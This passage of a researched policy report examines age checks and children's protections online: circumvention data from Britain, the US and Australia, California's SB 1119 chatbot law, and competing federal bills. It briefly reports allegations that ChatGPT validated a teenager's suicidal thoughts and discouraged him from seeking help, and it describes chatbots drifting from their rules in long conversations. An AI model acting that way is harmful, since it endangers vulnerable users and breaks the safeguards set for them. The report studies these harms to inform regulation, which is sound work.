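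Children's accounts suggest that few defeat the checks directly. A quarter of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. In a separate survey, 5% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had got round a strong age check in the past year, although 16% knew how. Ofcom cautions that children may not admit to getting round checks. They also have less need to do so when they can easily find a site without one by searching.

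The rules seem to have had less effect outside pornography. About one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds still spent time on dating apps with age checks in December 2025, and the share of children who reported seeing harmful content online did not change. Some social networks infer users' ages from their behaviour, as ChatGPT's age prediction does. Ofcom has serious doubts about some of these systems and thinks they may have failed to identify large numbers of children.

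### What Americans did when Pornhub blocked them

Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornography sites to verify that users are adults. Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, while its two largest competitors ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 adult internet users. It compares users in each state that lost access to Pornhub with users in states that had not, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after.

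Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, but total time on the leading sites fell by only about 10%, so the drop at Pornhub alone is a poor measure of how much the laws reduced pornography use. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had been spending on the top 25 adult sites.

| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that had ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
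| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Ended | 10 |

The restrictions therefore never applied to half of the time, which is a gap in coverage rather than a failure by users to comply. The restrictions ended only ten of the 50 hours they did cover.

Earlier studies could not separate these responses as clearly. Brown and colleagues cite two that used Google search data and found less interest in sites that complied and more in sites that did not. Google uses internet addresses to assign searches to states, so a person using a VPN appears to have left the state. The panel records kept each person's location fixed, but they missed private browsing and came mostly from desktop computers.

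The British fall of a third and the American fall of 10% measure different things. Ofcom counted visitors and missed some VPN use, whereas Brown and colleagues measured time spent and included VPN use. Coverage was also better in Britain, where all ten of the most popular sites introduced checks.

Neither figure covers children separately, and the American researchers found only conflicting indirect evidence about them. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back on adult sites less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, so teenagers might do the same. But time on adult sites fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without, which could mean that the laws stopped some children from using the family computer to visit them.

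### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, but neither children nor their parents face a penalty. *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, gave the first official total, which covered the first half of December.

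Counting children gives a different result from counting accounts, because one child may have accounts on several platforms and can open new ones. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered questions just before or around the start of the ban and again about three months later.

| Measure | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
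| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who had used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. This is partly because children can use some platforms, such as YouTube, without logging in, or can use someone else's account. The survey had no comparison group. The children were a few months older by the second round, and social media use usually rises with age, so the ban may have had a slightly larger effect than the table suggests.

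Most of the children who kept accounts did so with little effort. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18% said it had wrongly estimated their age, and 37% said their account gave their age as 16 or over. Help from parents and use of VPNs were less common. The platforms' failure to check was thus a bigger problem than children's evasion, though evasion might increase if the checks improved.

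Surveys of older children found even less compliance. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, surveyed 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15 and found that more than 60% of those with accounts before the ban still had access to at least one (Fortune, 2026). According to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, another survey in March and April found that about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports that the overall rate had dropped to 6% in a follow-up in June.

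*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), by the researchers behind those last two surveys, argues that a ban that is easy to evade may work only once enough of a teenager's friends obey it. Until then, a teenager who leaves is cut off from friends who stayed. In the regulator's survey, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, an early sign of a shift. The June result suggests that this was not enough to keep older teenagers off social media.

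A chatbot ban might work better in this respect, because a teenager who gives up a chatbot does not lose touch with classmates. But the teenager could also switch to another chatbot more easily, without having to persuade friends to switch too.

Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in Australian children's use of AI chatbots after the ban began. But most children could still use their usual platforms, so few had a reason to look for a replacement. They reported using messaging services and online games more often.

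A chatbot ban could also lead to a rise in unaware parents. Some parents in the survey may have assumed that the law had dealt with the problem and stopped asking (a lulling effect). Some children may also have become more secretive. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would leave a child with less help if something went wrong.

Australian officials have been slow to penalise companies. In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide on enforcement by mid-year (eSafety, 2026). By 19 August it had not gone to court to seek civil penalties, according to MLex (2026).

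### Four ways round a check

Reports of circumvention often combine four behaviours that have very different consequences for children.

Many of the people who avoid age checks are adults who are legally entitled to use the product but don't want to prove their age. An adult who uses a VPN for this does not remove a child's protection, so c and k do not change, and a rise in VPN use is weak evidence that a child safeguard has failed. Avoiding checks can still harm children indirectly if adults leave the sites that check ages for sites that don't. The unchecked sites then gain visitors and income and become easier for children to find, while other operators see that complying can lose them both. One unchecked site in Ofcom's data grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

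Parents sometimes help a child pass, for instance by completing the check themselves. This lowers k, much as leaving the cap off a medicine bottle does. A parent may have a good reason, for example if the child is a mature 17-year-old who uses a chatbot for coursework. A locked default would let that parent loosen one setting and leave the others on, but under a ban the parent can help only by presenting the child as an adult, which removes every protection. The company can also no longer alert that parent, because it doesn't know that the user is a child.

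Children can also get through on their own by giving a false age or borrowing an older person's account, and this too lowers k. Giving a false age is probably the most common method where a service relies on stated age, as the Australian answers suggest, and a stronger check would stop some of it. Borrowed accounts are harder to stop because a real adult passed the check. Repeating the check from time to time would catch some of them, but would also inconvenience every adult who had already passed.

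Finally, a child can move to a less protected product. This displacement lowers k and can also add to b, depending on where the child goes. A teenager who left Character.AI for a general chatbot with a working teen mode may well be safer, but one who left for a companion app that allows sexual role-play and has no plan for a suicidal user is probably worse off. Exclusion makes such moves more likely than a teen version does, because the child has to go elsewhere to have any conversation. Character.AI's stories and videos may keep some children on the service, but they are a poor substitute for talking with a companion.

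A child can leave chatbot companies' services altogether by running a model on a home computer. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, and when a model runs at home, no company estimates the user's age, refers them to a crisis line or alerts a parent. Rules imposed on chatbot companies would not cover this use either. Running a model takes a suitable computer and some technical confidence, so it is probably still much rarer than switching apps, but there seem to be no reliable figures on how many minors do it.

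### When leaks matter less

A safeguard that many children evade can still prevent a lot of harm if the children most at risk stay covered. Suppose ten children in a group of 100 face 60% of the total harm and the other 90 face 40%. Suppose also that the safeguard halves the harm for every child it covers, and that 46 of the 100 get round it.

| Who gets round it | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|
| 1 of the 10 at high risk and 45 of the others | 37% |
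| 8 of the 10 at high risk and 38 of the others | 18% |

The circumvention rate is 46% in both cases, but the protection prevents twice as much harm in the first. Full coverage would have cut harm by 50%, so about three-quarters of the benefit remains in the first case even though nearly half of the children evade the protection. These figures ignore displacement, which could reduce the benefit in either case.

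How much age checks help depends on the harm. Age checks on pornography probably do most for younger children who come across it by accident or out of brief curiosity. These children are less likely than older teenagers to search for another site or use a VPN. In one six-month period, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds had used a VPN, compared with 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds. If early exposure does the most damage, a check that older teenagers often evade could still be well worth having.

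Companion chatbots look closer to the second case. The teenagers most attached to a character, or with nobody else to confide in, have the strongest reason to look for a way back in or a replacement. A younger child who was only trying the app out may just do something else. As with the overdraft default, those who most need the protection may be the most likely to leave it. This fear is reasonable but untested, since nobody has published data that follow Character.AI's heaviest young users after the cut-off.

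### What the checks cost adults

To keep children out, a service has to ask adults for evidence of their age, and some adults would rather leave than provide it. In an Ofcom survey, 94% of people who had stopped using online pornography because they worried about proving their age had at least one concern about their personal data. These worries have some basis. Discord, a messaging platform, disclosed in October 2025 that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals about age, so the people at risk included users who had tried to correct a mistake about their age.

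A check can reveal much less than this. Some services process a face scan on the user's own device, and many outside checkers give the website only a pass or fail. Estimating age from a face also spares most adults from handing over a document. But these estimates are imprecise, so Ofcom wants services to set a threshold above 18 and ask anyone who appears younger for a second form of proof. This mainly inconveniences young adults. Many services in Ofcom's sample had no complete appeals process for adults the check wrongly turned away, and only six supplied figures on successful appeals.

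Age checks can also restrict lawful speech. In the magazine Reason, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown reports critics' objections that American age-verification laws infringe protected speech and drive both adults and minors to sites not covered by American rules. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law of this kind in 2025, but that case concerned pornography. An age check on a general chatbot would restrict adults' access to a much wider range of lawful conversation, and adults who had just shown their passport might not ask questions about illness, sexuality or debt. When Pornhub chose to block whole states, adults there lost access even if they were willing to prove their age.

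Brown and colleagues discuss a way to make age checks less intrusive and reduce the use of VPNs to avoid them. A phone or computer could establish its user's age once, during set-up, and pass the result to each website, an approach related to California's age signal. A VPN would no longer help, because the device would send the same answer wherever its user appeared to be. The approach would not work on websites that ignore the signal.

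## California's 2026 law on chatbot defaults for children

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which creates new protections for children who use chatbots, on 10 September 2026. Device-based age signals will help determine which users get these protections. The law is popularly called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help. The law lets children keep using chatbots, but it prescribes their default settings and requires companies to guard against some kinds of conversation regardless of what parents want. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, so nobody can measure its effects yet.

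### How a company learns who is a child

SB 1119 covers companion chatbots available in California and defines them by what they can do, regardless of how their makers advertise them. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that colleges or employers provide only for study or work. In their guide *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

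The operator of such a chatbot must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Many other states' chatbot laws protect a minor only once the company knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. A company can therefore benefit from not finding out, which California's law largely prevents.

App developers will usually get a user's age range under a second law, the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). From 2027, whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and the operating system will assign one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the law then treats the developer as knowing the user's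 age range wherever that person uses the service, even if the developer ignores the bracket.

The signal is accurate only if the age entered during setup is correct. A parent who sets up a child's phone can enter the right age, but if a 13-year-old sets up a phone alone and claims to be 20, the signal will identify them as an adult to every app on it.

A chatbot used through a web browser may get no age signal, in which case its operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The Attorney General proposed rules for that standard in May 2026. Eichen and Leong report that the draft rules accept face scans, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age. The operator may therefore have to require better evidence of age on the chatbot's website than in its app.

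Few companies with many adult customers are likely to choose the alternative of applying the child protections to everyone, because adults would have the children's time limits until the company actually knew they were adults. Read literally, the text would also prevent parents from loosening the settings under this option.

### Settings that only a parent can change

From July 2027, a child's account must start with four settings:

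- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones (persistent memory), with an exception for ages 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- The child can spend no more than two hours a day on all the operator's companion chatbots combined.

A parent can adjust each of these after linking accounts. Under the law, the default settings "shall not be changed" if no parent has linked an account. Families that do nothing therefore keep the strictest settings, whereas OpenAI's 2025 parental controls gave such families no protection. ChatGPT for Teens will have to change to comply, because at launch it left memory available and used break reminders instead of time limits.

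A teenager who wants looser limits must first involve a parent, as with Instagram's 13+ setting. Once their accounts are linked, the parent may also receive crisis alerts. However, the law does not specify how a company should check that the person linking is a parent. A teenager might be able to link to an older friend's account, or create a second account and pose as a parent.

The law requires a chatbot's memory to be off for children under 16 unless a parent turns it on. For those aged 16 and 17, a company may keep old conversations for the teenager to reopen, as long as it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The law also seems to let the company turn on full memory by default for this age group if effective controls stop memory from weakening its safety measures. For example, the company could prevent the chatbot from bringing up earlier conversations about self-harm. At any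 age, the chatbot may keep information needed for the child's safety or for preferences such as educational settings.

The time limits are much firmer than a reminder, but children can still get around them. The law does not say how long a break must last before a new session can begin, so a child might stop for a minute and start another hour. The daily limit is harder to avoid within one company's products, but a teenager with three chatbot apps from different companies could use them for six hours a day without breaking any of the limits.

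### Protections that a parent cannot lift

The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent certain behaviour towards children. It gives parents no power to waive this duty. The chatbot should not:

- encourage self-harm, disordered eating, drinking or drug use, or serious harm to others;
- engage in obscene or sexually abusive material with a child;
- express or simulate romantic interest;
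- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, or claim to understand the child through a special relationship;
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flatter the child excessively;
- discourage the child from taking breaks or from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern;
- ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going;
- encourage the child to get round parental controls or hide their use.

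A chatbot also may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device. It can still give suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

These rules follow Willis's advice to keep some protections in place even after someone opts out of a default. Because the duty is to take *reasonable measures*, one bad answer would not necessarily break the law. Much will depend on what courts consider reasonable for a product that can give a different answer each time.

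The law separately bars the features and controls it requires from using dark patterns, meaning designs that undermine people's ability to choose. This ban should rule out some of the tactics banks used against the overdraft default, but perhaps not a message at the end of each session saying that a parent can extend the time.

### Where the law relies on education

Operators must actively promote parental controls with reminders, updates, tutorials or similar messages meant to make more parents aware of them. This user education supports a default, so unlike in most of the campaigns described earlier, a child whose parent misses the message is still protected. But parents can use the same controls to loosen the defaults. A tutorial on "getting more from your teen's account" could satisfy the requirement while persuading parents to turn on memory. Regulators should therefore monitor what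 parents do after receiving these messages.

Children must also receive usage reminders and periodic notices that they are talking to an AI, in language suited to their age. The law sets no interval for either. Experiments on "not human" labels give little reason to expect the notices to have much effect. The hour-long limit will probably matter more than the reminders.

By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their designs with representative samples of children and parents to make sure people can find and use the safety features. They must also document their design decisions. Unlike the adult test for medicine caps, this test has no pass mark, such as a minimum share of parents who must be able to find the time limit.

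### What happens in a crisis

Each operator must have a plan to prevent its chatbot from promoting suicide or self-harm to children and to refer them to a crisis service. If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, connect the child directly to 988 (the national crisis line) or an equivalent service, or do both. It cannot choose to notify a parent if that might put the child at risk of serious harm, and when it does notify one, it must tell the child it is doing so.

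The law lets operators offer a crisis line instead of alerting parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that they will have to alert parents. Operators must tell a parent, where practicable, only once they know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot. They must then also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

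The choice between the two responses has some justification, since a teenager who expects every disclosure to reach a parent may stop disclosing. But the choice also means a parent who has linked accounts cannot rely on getting an alert.

### Audits, penalties and lawsuits

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Companies update their models so often that this could become a regular task. An operator that excludes children avoids this duty and most others. It only has to determine users' ages and publicly describe how it does so.

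The first outside audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, and then every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, so many small companion apps, which may have the weakest protections, will go unaudited for years. The auditor must record what the company did to test whether its safeguards work. The public will see only a high-level summary, while the Attorney General will get a fuller one and can demand the report itself for cause.

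Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages if a child is harmed because the company broke the rules on crisis response, reminders, default settings, AI notices or harmful conversations. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress, and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000.

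Families cannot sue under this law over a failed age check alone, even though a child wrongly classified as an adult may lose every other protection. Prosecutors can still act on such a failure, and the law does not stop families from suing under other laws.

### The gap from January to July 2027

SB 1119 repeals the duties to known minors in SB 243, the 2025 companion chatbot law. The repeal has no delayed date, so it takes effect when SB 1119 does, on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties do not begin until 1 July 2027. In the six months between, neither law will require operators to give known minors break reminders or take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from them.

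SB 243's other duties, including the suicide and self-harm protocol, will remain in force during the gap. The new duty to determine ages or protect everyone has no delayed start date. But an operator could choose in January to protect everyone, then argue that it doesn't have to apply any of the protections until they take effect in July.

The gap is probably an accident. TechNet, a technology trade group, had complained that SB 1119 duplicated SB 243, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested aligning the two. Lawmakers then deleted the older duties without matching the dates. According to a California Assembly analysis, another bill, SB 300, would have strengthened the duty on sexual content in the same section of the code. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) records that the bill moved to the inactive file on 30 August.

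Losing the reminder that appears every three hours is unlikely to do much harm. The lapse in the duty on sexual images is more worrying, mainly at companies that do only what the law requires. Lawmakers could fix it with an urgency bill, which would take effect immediately.

### From a vetoed ban to locked defaults

California lawmakers had first tried a stricter approach. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions. This standard would have been very hard to meet, because a company can make harmful answers rare and still be unable to show that its chatbot could not foreseeably give one.

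Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that it might amount to a total ban on children's use of chatbots. He also argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely and judge its output, and that they would not learn this if they were kept away from it. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses.

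Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, and OpenAI then prepared competing ballot measures. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, with age checks, parental controls and limits on simulated romance. The alliance was unexpected because, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before. Other child safety groups objected to the measure's contents and to an AI company helping to write its own rules. Children Now, one of these groups, said the measure had many loopholes and was hard to enforce. The sponsors put it on hold, and lawmakers used its framework as a starting point for SB 1119.

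SB 1119 avoids the outright ban that Newsom feared. Some companies may still exclude children to escape the audits, the time limits and most of the legal risk.

### What changed between June and September

The Assembly committee's analysis covers the draft of 25 June. The table compares it with the final law.

| Subject | June draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Conversations deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to memory | Memory off; exception for ages 16–17; no 48-hour deletion |
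| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off at all times |
| Session limit | One hour per conversation | One hour of continuous use |
| Alerts to linked parents | Within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of harm | For imminent suicide or self-harm, and only if the company does not offer a crisis line instead |
| Risk assessment | Every year, using data from actual use | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
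| Audits | Every year | Every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Public evidence | Yearly report by the Attorney General; researchers can use anonymised audit data | High-level audit summaries |
| Families' lawsuits | Punitive damages available | Actual damages only |

Some of the changes strengthened the protections. Under the new session limit, a child can't reset the clock by opening another conversation, as seemed possible with ChatGPT's break reminders. The final law also added the limits on romantic interest, special relationships and emotional reliance. It replaced a disputed ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers with one on excessive praise or flattery.

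Amendments weakened the bill's enforcement and public reporting provisions. Lawmakers added a general duty to keep chatbots from posing an unreasonable risk to minors, then removed it before passage, according to successive versions collected by CalMatters (2026). The Assembly approved the bill on 31 August (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that amendments three days earlier had narrowed families' right to sue, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak with the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and no published evidence shows that Altman caused the changes.

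The loss of researchers' access is the most serious change for anyone who wants to know whether the defaults work. The law does not require companies to publish how many children they cover, how many parents loosen each setting or what happens to children afterwards, though they could still do so.

### Supporters, opponents and the courts

The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4. Adam Raine's parents call it "a serious and much needed step forward" in *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy made the basic argument for defaults, that parents cannot realistically keep up with every new control.

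OpenAI came to support the bill. Its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. The letter also argues for keeping memory, which the company says helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. The law partly addresses this by letting companies retain what they need for a child's safety while ordinary memory is off.

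Trade groups said in July that it was too early to judge SB 243 and that fixed time limits did not suit every product. The California Chamber of Commerce questioned how a company could predict severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" when children differ so much. A group representing startups said the audits would cost small companies disproportionately, a complaint largely addressed by the later exemption. Some child advocates opposed the bill, or supported it only conditionally, because they wanted stronger limits on simulated friendship.

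No lawsuit against SB 1119 was known by early December 2026, but cases against related laws suggest what one might argue. In November, Meta, Google and TikTok challenged AB 1709, a California law signed the same day as SB 1119 that restricts addictive social media features for under-16s. Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that they rely on the First Amendment and Section 230. EPIC, a privacy group that supports such laws, says in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that a judge rejected similar arguments in August and ruled that addictive feed design was not protected speech. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* covers a separate case, in which a trade group argues that mandatory mental health labels force companies to speak for the government.

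Under the judge's reasoning in August, SB 1119's limits on time and notifications seem fairly safe from a free-speech challenge because they govern how a product works. Limits on praise or emotional support are more vulnerable because they concern what the chatbot says and are harder to define. The Assembly committee's staff argue that a chatbot's own output may not be protected speech, but no authoritative ruling has settled this. If a court strikes down one part of SB 1119, the rest can remain in force.

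### A 15-year-old without a linked parent

Suppose a 15-year-old in Fresno downloads a chatbot app in September 2027. Her father entered her real age when he set up her phone, so the app receives a signal that she is between 13 and 15. The company allows children to use the app, and nobody links a parent's account to hers.

Her chatbot starts with memory and notifications turned off. After an hour of continuous use it stops, and after two hours in total it is unavailable until the next day. She can't change this, and neither can her father unless he links his account. The company has to promote its parental controls, but it may have no way to contact him except through her. If she has used up her time and needs help with an essay at 10 pm, she can open another company's chatbot and get up to two more hours.

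If a girl whose account isn't linked to a parent asks the chatbot to be her boyfriend, the company must have taken reasonable measures to make it decline. If she says she feels suicidal, the chatbot must refer her to a crisis service. If the company decides the danger is imminent, it must offer her a direct connection to a crisis line, because there is no linked parent to notify. Her father may learn nothing unless she tells him. If the company later discovers that she has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable, which could be difficult without his contact details.

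If she had set up the phone herself and claimed to be 19, the signal would identify her as an adult. She would then get the adult version, with none of these limits, unless the company found out her real age some other way.

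## How a rule could be written and tested

Two bills in Congress and a think tank's proposal would treat a 15-year-old differently. The CHATBOT Act would require a parent's consent before she could open an account. The SAFE KIDS Act would let her start using the chatbot right away and limit what it could say to her, but would leave any limit on her hours to a parent. Under the proposal from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), nothing would change unless a parent switched on a setting that signals to apps that a child is using the phone.

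### Who sets the default and who can lift it

| | CHATBOT Act (as introduced) | SAFE KIDS Act | ITIF's child flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protections | Users the company knows are under 18 | Everyone, until the company verifies that they are adults | Users of a device on which someone has switched on the flag |
| What applies at the start | The strictest settings for time, rewards, notifications and purchases | Rules against harmful and manipulative replies | Nothing; once the flag is on, apps block age-restricted content |
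| Who can lift it | A parent with a family account | Nobody, short of proof of adulthood | Whoever controls the device's settings |
| Proof needed | A parent's verifiable consent | An age estimate, or a signal from the device or app store | None |

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) requires children under 13 to have a family account, which a parent controls. A parent of a teenager can consent to an ordinary account instead. The company must then keep the teenager's settings at their most protective level until the parent creates a family account and changes them. These defaults are locked, like California's, but a teenager whose parent ignores the request for consent gets no account.

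The April text has some large gaps. It does not specify a time limit, and a literal reading of "most protective" would set it at zero. The fixed settings for teenagers without a family account do not cover memory. The bill also applies only to services whose primary function is a chatbot, and only to registered users. A chatbot built into a social network, or one that works without an account, might therefore fall outside it.

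The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* regulates chatbot conversations more than settings. For example, it bars companies from knowingly or recklessly offering children a chatbot that promotes isolation from friends or encourages them to keep secrets from a parent. Companies must also offer tools to limit time and memory, but parents have to find and use them. A family that does nothing gets no such limits unless the company's own risk assessment leads it to add them.

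*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) sets out ITIF's proposal that Congress require operating systems to offer the flag during set-up and later in the settings, and require services with age-restricted content to check for it. Under California's age signal, every device asks for an age during set-up, whereas ITIF's flag stays off unless a parent thinks to turn it on.

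Lawmakers also disagree about how far parents should be able to loosen a default. At an August hearing on a related bill, Cruz argued that parents should be able to let a chatbot remember more, for instance to help a child learn a language. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory put children at risk (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). A rule could satisfy both senators by letting parents extend memory up to a set limit.

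### Where the proposals stand

Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act with two colleagues on 28 April 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 5 August and sent it to the full Senate. Cruz says in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that the amended bill keeps parental consent and the protective defaults for teenagers. The bill also requires reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts.

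Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June. In August, the committee did not vote on the bill but moved parts of it into other bills. According to the Office of Senator John Curtis, the CHATBOT Act incorporated the SAFE KIDS Act's regular disclosures that the user is talking to AI and its alerts to parents when a child asks about suicide. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which the committee approved the same day, incorporated the ban on advertising to children. Neither list of transferred provisions includes the audits or the rule that treats unverified users as children.

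ITIF's flag is a recommendation to Congress and not yet a bill.

In June, the House passed a package of children's online safety measures by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that many senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). For user education, the package requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to publish resources on using chatbots responsibly. A stricter Senate bill, the GUARD Act, would require age verification and restrict companion chatbots for minors. *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April.

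### One model for every family

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that Congress would be choosing one way to raise a teenager. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) points out that some parents supervise closely while others set general rules, and that they expect different things of an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. But the bill would make every covered company build the same monitoring system. EFF would let parents who want such a system choose a service that offers one, and have regulators enforce existing law.

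That alternative is an optional control, and very few families used such controls on Instagram and Snapchat. A default also restricts parents less than EFF suggests, because they can choose looser settings. It mainly affects teenagers whose parents express no preference, and the company would choose the setting for them if the law didn't.

EFF's objection to parental consent is stronger. If a parent never answers the company's message, the teenager can't use the chatbot, and many parents don't know whether their teenager uses one. Teenagers might also lie about their age to avoid the consent step. Many of the children who kept accounts despite Australia's social media ban had registered a false age. A teenager who lies gets the adult chatbot, without the protective settings. California requires strict settings but not parental permission, which gives teenagers less reason to lie.

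Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects to uniformity for a different reason, which is that the bill prescribes family accounts and a list of controls, while a standard based on outcomes would leave companies free to find something better. The paper also criticizes the bill as vague about how a company would establish that an adult is the child's parent. Both points are fair. In support of the first, medicine caps improved under a rule that set how many children had to fail to open them and left the design to manufacturers.

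### Time limits

Ambrose calls government time caps "a blunt mandate" that undermines parents' authority. ITIF also argues that these caps duplicate features most platforms already have, invite free-speech lawsuits, and fail when children open a second account or use a friend's.

Parents remain in charge if they can change a default limit. A feature that families have to find and switch on is no substitute for a default. The objection that teenagers will evade the limit is stronger, since they can also switch to another company's app.

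The more serious weakness is that nobody has shown that a time limit makes chatbots safer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) justifies the limits by the risk of "chatbot drift", in which a chatbot departs from its rules as a conversation goes on. But the bill asks the Government Accountability Office to find out how many messages or how much time it takes for drift to occur, so its sponsors evidently don't know. If drift is the main worry, a cap on the length of each conversation would address it more directly than a daily limit, which also stops a pupil who has spent two hours on homework. A daily limit makes more sense as protection against lost sleep or dependence, but even then the choice of two hours over three is a guess.

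### Age checks for everyone

ITIF argues against checking every user because identity checks make people disclose who they are and some adults have no government ID. Ambrose prefers age estimation to ID checks and cites a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates ages from faces. That figure means little without the error rate for adults, because software that classified everyone as a child would score 100%.

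This objection applies most strongly to the SAFE KIDS Act, which requires companies to estimate every account holder's age and repeat the check periodically. When two signals conflict, companies must use the younger age, which protects more children but also restricts more adults. But the act lets companies rely on an age signal from the phone or app store, so most adults might never have to scan their faces.

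The CHATBOT Act, by contrast, requires no age check. It applies when a company knows a user's age or when the circumstances imply it. EFF predicts that companies will check everyone anyway to avoid liability. Past behaviour suggests otherwise. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of how chatbots restrict children under 13, observes that online services can often identify child users but claim they cannot and take no action. Companies might behave differently under a law that counts implied knowledge, so EFF could still be right.

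A child flag avoids checking adults' ages, but it relies on parents to set it. Setting one flag per device is much less work than changing settings in every app, so more parents would probably use it than used Instagram's supervision, though no figures exist. Requiring an answer during set-up, as California's signal does, would probably help more. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donor experiment, far more people agreed to donate when they had to choose than when they had to opt in.

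### Teenagers who need private help

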